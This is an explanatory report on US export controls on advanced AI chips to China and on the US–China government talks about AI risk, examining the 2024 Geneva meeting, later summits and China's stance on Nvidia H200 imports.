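# US chip export controls and the US–China talks on AI risk

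## What are the chip controls and the AI risk talks?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models, and of chipmaking tools, the machines, parts and software used to manufacture chips. These restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence for it. Since November 2023 the two governments have also met occasionally to discuss the dangers of AI. China used the first meeting devoted to that subject, in Geneva in May 2024, to protest against the controls. Politicians of both US parties call the controls non-negotiable. The open questions are whether Washington could ever offer to ease them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and whether its refusal to do so doomed the talks.

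### Who can withhold compute

An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, and each round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A developer with more computing power, or compute, can train a larger model on more data, or try more ideas in the same month. Compute still matters after training because the model needs it to produce every answer, and a model working on a long task by itself uses far more than one answering a single question. Better algorithms and data also help, but chips have to be physically shipped across borders, while an algorithm can be emailed. The largest AI data centres need hundreds of thousands of chips.

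Very few firms can make these chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-selling AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese and American companies supply most of the equipment for other steps, such as depositing and etching thin layers of material. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data. A refusal to sell at any of these points is hard to get around, but Washington cannot make that decision for every supplier. The US government therefore had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their rules on chipmaking tools closer to its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

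The official reason for the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that models trained on advanced chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also cites the need to keep US technological leadership. Officials were worried about how the Chinese state would use AI, whereas much of the concern behind the talks is about harm that AI might cause no matter who uses it.

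### How the controls work

The legal power for the chip controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the executive branch list controlled items and require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and issues the licences. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so BIS can tighten or loosen the controls very quickly. BIS can also act without a general rule by telling individual companies that they need a licence. In the spring of 2025 it did this to Nvidia, for its H20 chip, and to the makers of chip-design software.

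Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. This seldom happens in practice, although BIS made clear in 2023 that approval remains possible. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale without a default answer. A change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can therefore open a market while the chip stays on the control list.

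In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its review of license applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Donald Trump had already announced that the US would allow such sales for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for the eased review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them over the internet. Applications that don't meet these conditions still face a presumption of denial.

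BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad, because controls on exports from the US alone would achieve little when TSMC ships from Taiwan. The rule puts a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if US technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if the plant that made it relies on American equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. BIS extended the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, to advanced computing chips bound for China in 2022, and to chipmaking tools in 2024. Separately, the Entity List names companies that suppliers need a licence to supply. It covers only those companies, and the Congressional Research Service describes Chinese companies that restructured, or bought through unlisted partners, to avoid it.

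The controls restrict AI chips based on their arithmetic performance, and HBM based on its bandwidth (the speed at which data moves) relative to the size of the memory stack. For chipmaking tools, BIS considers the type of machine and often the factory that will use it, so a tool may be allowed at a plant making older chips but forbidden at one making advanced chips. Much of the trade in tools remains legal, though direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

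The rules came in three main rounds. In October 2022 BIS imposed the first country-wide controls on advanced chips and the tools to make them, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The chip limits applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering connection speed and instead set limits based on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area, which covered the modified chips too. Nvidia then made another chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking tools, and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

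### Measuring a chip

The yardstick since October 2023 is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers that it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A typical AI chip does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. Where the results still differ, BIS uses the highest. It doesn't count the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with this shortcut, and BIS counts half of that, 989.5 trillion.

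| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP (the line above × 16) | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Chip area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The October 2023 rule puts any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more under the strictest control. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the H20's is about half of it. A lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 is 32 points below the 2,400 TPP limit and a few tenths below the 3.2 density limit, so Nvidia plainly designed it to fit the rule.

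TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory, which is shown in the bottom row of the table. The H200 does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher. Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, but running one often depends on memory bandwidth, and for that work the H20 is much better than its TPP suggests. BIS has since added bandwidth to its tests. The more lenient review introduced in January 2026 applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies.

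BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. For years Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips in, say, Malaysia and use them over the internet, a practice known as remote access. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on.

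### The official contacts on AI risk

The AI risk talks are official meetings between the US and Chinese governments on the dangers of AI. They are separate from the trade talks, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been involved in both, and from the unofficial dialogues among scholars and former officials. The most serious subjects they could cover are extreme risks, meaning catastrophic dangers such as AI-aided biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Most of the contacts listed here were summits where AI was one of many topics.

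- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping note the need to address the risks of advanced AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which houses BIS, send officials to the first meeting on AI risk and safety.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
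- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi meet, and their governments agree to a new round of AI safety talks, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- 19–20 September 2026: Bessent presses Chinese officials for a channel on AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- 24 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi meet at the White House, in a summit that ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits with launching a regular dialogue on AI.
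- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi meet for an hour, with the chip controls still in dispute, as described by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Washington summit also produced the incident channel, through which each government is to alert the other to serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed it. The US officially calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for all AI. Its next exchange was due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent said by 11 November that the two countries had launched a dialogue, but the report comes from a Russian state outlet, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI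 Dialogue* (2026), and he may have meant only the September agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### Three meanings of linkage

In diplomacy, linkage means allowing progress on one issue only in exchange for concessions on another. The word became common under President Richard Nixon, whose government tried to tie arms control with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere. In the debate over chips and AI safety, people use it to mean three different things.

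The loosest link between the controls and the talks is mention, where a delegation brings up the controls at a meeting about AI risk, to complain or to explain, and the meeting continues. Neither side loses much by this, and it can happen even when one government has said the controls are not up for discussion.

Making the talks depend on the controls is a bigger step. China might refuse to set a date for another session until Washington eased a rule, or walk out if it added one. The US could threaten tighter controls if China stayed away. The controls would then determine whether the two sides talk at all, though neither has promised anything about AI safety.

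Linkage in the full sense is a trade in which the US eases some of its chip controls and China makes commitments on AI safety, or a chips-for-safety exchange for short. It would need much more than the other two, because both governments would have to agree on what the chips and the commitments were worth, and each would want a way to check whether the other had kept its word.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A Chinese protest at a meeting shows that the controls came up, but not whether China would have stayed away over them, much less whether it would have offered anything on safety in exchange for their removal. The American refusal is also ambiguous, because an official who calls the controls non-negotiable has ruled out a trade but may be willing to listen to a complaint.

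A bargain can also link the controls to trade without involving AI safety. In July 2025 BIS lifted its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service objected to this kind of dealing, saying that the US used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over national security decisions.

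## What happened when China raised the controls in 2024?

The Chinese government says it protested against US technology restrictions at the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024. Accounts from Americans who worked on the talks differ on how far the protest went. Some recall complaints that took over the conversation, while others say China refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted the chip controls. Six months later, in Lima, China joined the US in a statement about AI and nuclear weapons, although Washington had offered no relief from the controls.

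### From Woodside to Geneva

The Geneva meeting grew out of the November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where Biden and Xi agreed to restore contact between their armed forces, act against the fentanyl trade, and bring government experts together on the risks of advanced AI. The military contacts resumed quickly, with the top generals speaking by telephone in December and lower-ranking officials meeting in January, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The AI experts took six months to meet. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in April, as Reuters reported in TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

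The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits it with helping to make the Geneva talks possible. After the Woodside summit, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that if the two governments couldn't agree on common aims, they risked creating "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

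US officials tried to keep expectations low. On a press call the Friday before the meeting, one said the delegations would exchange views on the technical risks of AI, with no joint statement or joint research. The official added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). The talks would focus on the risk and safety of advanced systems, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that the two sides would also discuss what each meant by "risk" and "safety" and explain their domestic approaches.

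Washington had ruled out bargaining over the controls, but the format it had announced still allowed China to protest against them. Officials on the call described the meeting as a chance for each side to raise its "respective areas of concern", and they planned to use it to complain about China's own uses of AI, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence as officials express concerns* (2024).

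### Who sat on each side

About nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a translation of the ministry's statement in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

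Outsiders have had to infer China's expectations largely from the people it sent. Geopolitechs concluded from the delegation's make-up that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a matter of US–China relations, much like the two countries' climate talks, with AI safety a secondary concern. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a similar view in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the Americans expected a detailed discussion of extreme risks and brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

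Besides the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, China sent officials from four bodies that deal with technology or the economy: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, and the state planning agency. The two named American leaders were policy officials. Most later accounts contrast American experts with Chinese diplomats, which is a little too simple. Still, the officials from the four Chinese bodies may have known little about advanced AI models, and neither government named anyone below the chairs.

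### What each government reported

After a diplomatic meeting, each government usually publishes a short summary, known as a readout. The White House issued the American readout, and Yang's department at the Foreign Ministry issued the Chinese one. The Chinese government's website carried an English version of the Chinese readout, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

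| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meeting | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What the two sides discussed | Each country's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance, and AI's part in economic and social development |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
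| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
| The other side's complaint | No mention | No mention |
| What should follow | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the two presidents agreed at Woodside |

In their summaries, both governments reported an exchange about the risks of AI, and neither reported a walkout or a breakdown. Each included only its own complaint, so someone who read the White House summary alone would not know that China had raised the controls.

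China's protest takes up one sentence. The English version on the government website refers to a "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression", while Geopolitechs translated the ministry's words as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". In both versions, the ministry formally objects but does not make further talks conditional on a change in US policy.

The ministry did not mention chips either. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based analyst, had no doubt that it meant the Commerce Department's export controls, and predicted in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that they would remain a sore point in future talks. The ministry may also have had other measures in mind. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that Biden had signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment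 in China's AI industry. Reuters had also recently reported that the Biden administration was considering how to keep the most advanced American AI models out of Chinese hands. From Beijing's point of view, the restrictions were still expanding when its delegation flew to Geneva.

Readouts are poor evidence of a meeting's tone. The White House wanted to show that its diplomacy with China was working, and the Foreign Ministry wanted China to look like a responsible participant in AI governance, so both had reason to leave out any quarrel. But the press coverage also points to some common ground. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

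Tech Policy Press later described Geneva as a meeting about military uses of AI. That is probably too narrow, since neither government mentioned military AI in its readout or listed its defence ministry among the participants.

### What people involved said later

The Chinese delegation tried to get the US to reverse its tightening limits on technology transfers, rather than only complain about them, according to an account published in June 2024 on the website China-US Focus. The most detailed accounts appeared in the run-up to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments were considering new talks.

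The best-sourced of these is the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on four people who attended. They recalled that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to the export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

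Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives a blunter account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the Americans outlined the areas of greatest shared risk, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. He takes this as proof that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap with the US in AI. His account supports the article's argument for tighter controls, and he doesn't say whether he attended the talks.

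The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) makes the strongest claim. Citing people familiar with the talks, it reports that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the US lifted its controls on advanced chips. If that is right, China did more than complain about the controls. It came to Geneva with a precondition that Washington had publicly rejected days earlier.

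Singer also writes that a "chips for safety" deal "was rejected in 2024", which would mean that someone had at least suggested a trade. He doesn't say who proposed it, whether this happened in Geneva, or what China would have promised. No other account describes such an offer, so his remark is weak evidence that China ever offered a safety commitment.

Two Biden officials spoke to the Los Angeles Times under their own names, though mostly about China's motives. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubted that the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He pointed out that leaders of China's top AI labs openly complain about a shortage of compute. On this reading, the delegates who called the American concerns theoretical were taking a bargaining position. The paper doesn't quote Remler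 on what anyone in Geneva said about the controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more inclined to take the Chinese at their word. He thought they found talk of losing control over AI rather abstract because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications, and that they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a "trap". He believed Xi and Wang Yi had sincerely authorised the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

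Center, the other co-chair of the American delegation, remains wary of such meetings. National Public Radio interviewed him about his doubts in September 2026, two days before Trump and Xi met in Washington (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

### Did China refuse to discuss safety?

All these accounts agree that the Chinese side raised the controls, and most suggest that it did so at length. The evidence that it refused to discuss safety is much weaker. Both the Chinese and American readouts describe an exchange on AI risks, although the White House could have reported a refusal if it had wanted to blame Beijing. Sullivan also gave a milder account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), where he wrote that Geneva produced no significant results but that the two sides identified critical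 areas of risk that needed more work. They could hardly have done that if one of them had refused to talk about risk.

The accounts can be partly reconciled. The Chinese officials may have spoken in general terms about AI risk, as their readout suggests, but declined to discuss the technical details the Americans had come for, citing the controls. An American expert who had prepared for months might well remember that as a refusal to discuss safety. The Economist reports, shortly before its stronger claim, that China has resisted "detailed discussions" with the US. This reading fits most of the evidence, but it is a guess about what happened in private talks.

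American officials promised almost nothing in public before the meeting, which is also some reason to doubt that the delegation arrived with high hopes. Breaking Defense reported that they seemed "at pains to lower expectations." The delegation may have privately hoped for more, or its members may remember their hopes as higher than they were.

The number of accounts also makes the case look stronger than it is. Several came out within days of one another, and their anonymous sources may include the same people, or the officials quoted by name elsewhere. The story has been repeated so often that it is now common knowledge. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also traces the stalled meeting to a mismatch between political and technical delegates. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, described some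 past efforts as "energetic airings of grievances", which comes close to repeating the Brookings warning of three years before.

Almost all of this testimony is American, and no Chinese participant seems to have published a detailed account of the day. The closest substitute is *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), an article that two Tsinghua scholars wrote for the state-run China Daily two weeks later. They repeated the official description of the meeting almost word for word, then listed the obstacles to further cooperation. They began with the American effort to "suppress" Chinese technology, including export controls that they didn't expect Washington to loosen soon. They then listed the technology alliances that the US was building against China and the difficulty of regulating a technology that changes so fast.

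Sun and Zhang still recommended a regular dialogue, designed to survive the coming US election, and small joint projects in areas of common concern. Their university was the Chinese partner in the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, so they were probably more favourable to talks than many officials in Beijing. But their views show that a well-connected Chinese expert could resent the controls, expect them to stay, and want to keep talking.

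They also offer a less suspicious explanation for why the delegations talked past each other. They say American officials worry about misuse of AI, economic disruption, election interference and uncontrollable weapons, while China puts more weight on economic development. The dangers China emphasizes most are threats to national security and social stability, such as leaked data and false information. A Chinese official with those priorities might find runaway AI a strange subject for a first meeting.

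### From Beijing to Lima

Official contact on AI continued after the protest in Geneva. In August 2024 Sullivan made his first visit to China as national security adviser, meeting Xi, Wang and a senior general over three days in Beijing. According to the White House transcript of his closing press conference, he said the two sides had discussed work towards another round of AI safety talks.

The controls came up on the same trip. Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" in which the Chinese repeated their public position and he defended the American policy of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a small number of technologies. They didn't agree, but he thought the discussion was useful because each side could explain its concerns. He reported no Chinese demand that Washington loosen the controls before another AI meeting, but an American official trying to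 show progress might have kept such a demand to himself.

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump had won the US election. They agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan's briefing that day, published by the White House, the two countries had never said this together before. He conceded that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried about the long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in the field.

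The agreement was harder to get than its wording suggests. The State Department had been pressing China on the point since before Geneva. When a reporter at the briefing recalled that China had refused weeks earlier to endorse similar language from an international meeting in Seoul, Sullivan declined to explain the change. In his 2026 article, he wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed such language elsewhere and China did not want to be seen to differ from Moscow.

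Work on the statement began more than a year before Lima, so it must have started before November 2023, well before the Geneva meeting. At most, Geneva helped along a negotiation that was already under way, although *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, treats the nuclear agreement as a product of the Geneva talks.

Xi complained about the chip controls at the same meeting where he accepted the nuclear statement. In his opening remarks he alluded to the "small yard, high fence" policy. Sullivan said that Chinese leaders regularly objected to the controls in public and in private, especially those on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. In reply, Biden repeated that the controls existed because the US would not sell high-end technology that China could use against it or its allies. Sullivan added that the controls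 affected only a very small part of the two countries' trade, and that the administration would urge its successor to keep them.

The Lima statement is the best evidence from 2024 that China did not make every agreement on AI depend on the controls. Xi objected to the controls and Biden refused to change them, yet they still issued the statement. But China gave up very little by agreeing to it. The statement put no limit on the models that Chinese companies could build, and McGuire argues that nuclear weapons are probably the only area where both countries would willingly give up a military use of AI. China's agreement is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its AI industry without getting chips in return.

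The Biden administration did not ease its chip controls in return for China's cooperation on nuclear weapons. In December 2024, within weeks of the summit, BIS introduced its third main round of controls.

The second round that Sullivan had discussed in Beijing never took place under Biden. During the transition, he advised Trump's team to take up the dialogue, but he told the Los Angeles Times that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The two governments did not agree to resume official AI safety talks until May 2026.

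## What does China want, and what are the chips worth to it?

When China protested in Geneva in 2024, the US was refusing to sell it advanced AI chips. By May 2026, when the two governments agreed to resume official AI talks, Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200s for China, and Beijing was keeping them out. Chinese officials still condemn the controls, but they now object most strongly to new ones and seem in no hurry to buy the chips already on offer.

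### China's stated demands

The Chinese government does not seem to have published a list of the changes it wants. It could ask for finished chips, chipmaking tools, remote access to chips abroad, the removal of Chinese companies from the Entity List, or a promise that Washington will add no more controls. Its ministries usually comment after the US acts, in language broad enough to cover all five.

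In June 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close what it saw as loopholes in the chip rules. He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" and stop discriminating against China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Taken literally, that demands an end to every control, but it gives an American negotiator no specific proposal to respond to.

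The reaction to the remote access rule in November was sharper. The day after the US announced it, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion and accused the US of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries complained that the rule went against what the two sides had agreed, and the Ministry of Commerce cited a consensus between the two presidents. Neither explained what that consensus was, but the complaint makes sense only if Beijing thinks it limits new US controls.

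None of these three statements mentions chipmaking tools or the Entity List, or contains a request for licences for better chips. Beijing also has grievances beyond export controls. In October the Ministry of Commerce protested when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Xi's own remarks are more general. He told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the world must help poorer countries build their capacity and avoid "new historical injustices" in AI. A month later, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, quoted him in a speech at a United Nations event and added that a few countries and companies must not monopolize AI resources (Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*). Sun also called for stable supply chains and never mentioned chips or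 the United States, but the American controls are the obvious target.

Chinese scholars can be more specific. Three research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance discussed the chip trade at length in the university's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access, and they expected step-by-step talks on technical questions rather than a sweeping removal of the controls. They also called chips the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue, which comes close to linking the chip trade to that dialogue. But they are junior academics, and no ministry has made that connection in the statements above.

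Consultants who follow Chinese policy see a similar shift. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing, which would tolerate the existing controls if Washington did not suddenly escalate. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also noted less urgency. The events of November fit this view well. China pushes hardest for an end to new controls, and remote access is the most urgent case because the US restricted it most recently.

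China's purchases of chipmaking equipment are better evidence of what it wants than its official statements. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, ahead of tighter Dutch rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. These machines print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks inputs to AI such as computing power, estimates that Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before the US restricted it. Beijing has shown no comparable reluctance to import products that help China make its own chips.

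### Why Beijing turned down chips

China used to buy whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. Its companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US stopped the sales in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Washington lifted that restriction in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The same thing happened with the much more powerful H200. By May 2026 the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though more companies had licences.

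Beijing began to relent that month. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI start-up DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. China was now licensing imports of the chip case by case, as Washington already did for exports (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

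By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

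The three common explanations for this have different implications for a chips-for-safety exchange. If Beijing wants self-reliance, an offer of chips may be worth little to it. If Beijing is bargaining, the offer may be worth more than it admits. If it fears dependence on the US or hidden flaws in the chips, the terms of sale could matter as much as the chips.

Self-reliance is the aim that best explains Beijing's chip policy. Trivium China points out that American controls serve this aim by forcing Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. A government with this aim would admit foreign chips only for work that domestic chips can't do, which is roughly what happened. Reuters cites a report that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run their models, while allowing some H200s for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had already tried to train a model on Huawei's chips,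 with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia's. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July approvals as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips while Chinese manufacturers improved their own.

Chinese chipmakers also have reason to support the policy, since large imports of H200s would take customers away from them. The Fudan researchers write that these companies supplied over 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts their deliveries at 1.65 million.

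Fear of dependence is one of the main reasons to want self-reliance, so the two motives are hard to separate. Washington allowed the H20, stopped it and allowed it again within about three months, so no Chinese company could sensibly plan a data centre around it. The Fudan researchers say that the mandatory testing of H200s in the United States has raised Chinese concerns about tampering and hidden "backdoors". They also object to the US government's share of the revenue, which they think Beijing could see as a fee on China's computing infrastructure.

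Beijing probably doesn't regard the security risk as decisive. It has let ByteDance and Tencent install thousands of H200s. Officials would be unlikely to have allowed that at two of the country's most important technology companies if they believed the chips contained a working backdoor. The rule that most of the chips must stay outside the mainland would reduce the risk, but Reuters gives the growth of domestic chipmakers as the reason for it.

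The evidence that Beijing is refusing chips as a bargaining tactic is weaker. It could be feigning disinterest to get better chips or easier terms, but it would eventually have to say what terms it would accept, and it doesn't seem to have done so. The press reports also attribute the July approvals to a shortage of compute in China, not to any American concession. Still, an outsider can't easily tell patient bargaining from real indifference, and Beijing can use a refusal for bargaining even if it began as industrial policy.

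Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, worth more than $35 billion at list price. What China wants therefore depends on whether one means the companies that train AI models or the government, which decides what they may import and would negotiate with Washington.

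### How much compute China makes

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. An H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed, and an H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory bandwidth, so it understates the H20. It also ignores software quality, so it probably overstates Huawei's chips, which are harder to program.

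Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. McGuire's estimate is lower: he says China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms this year. He doesn't explain his method, but his comparison presumably also covers American companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon.

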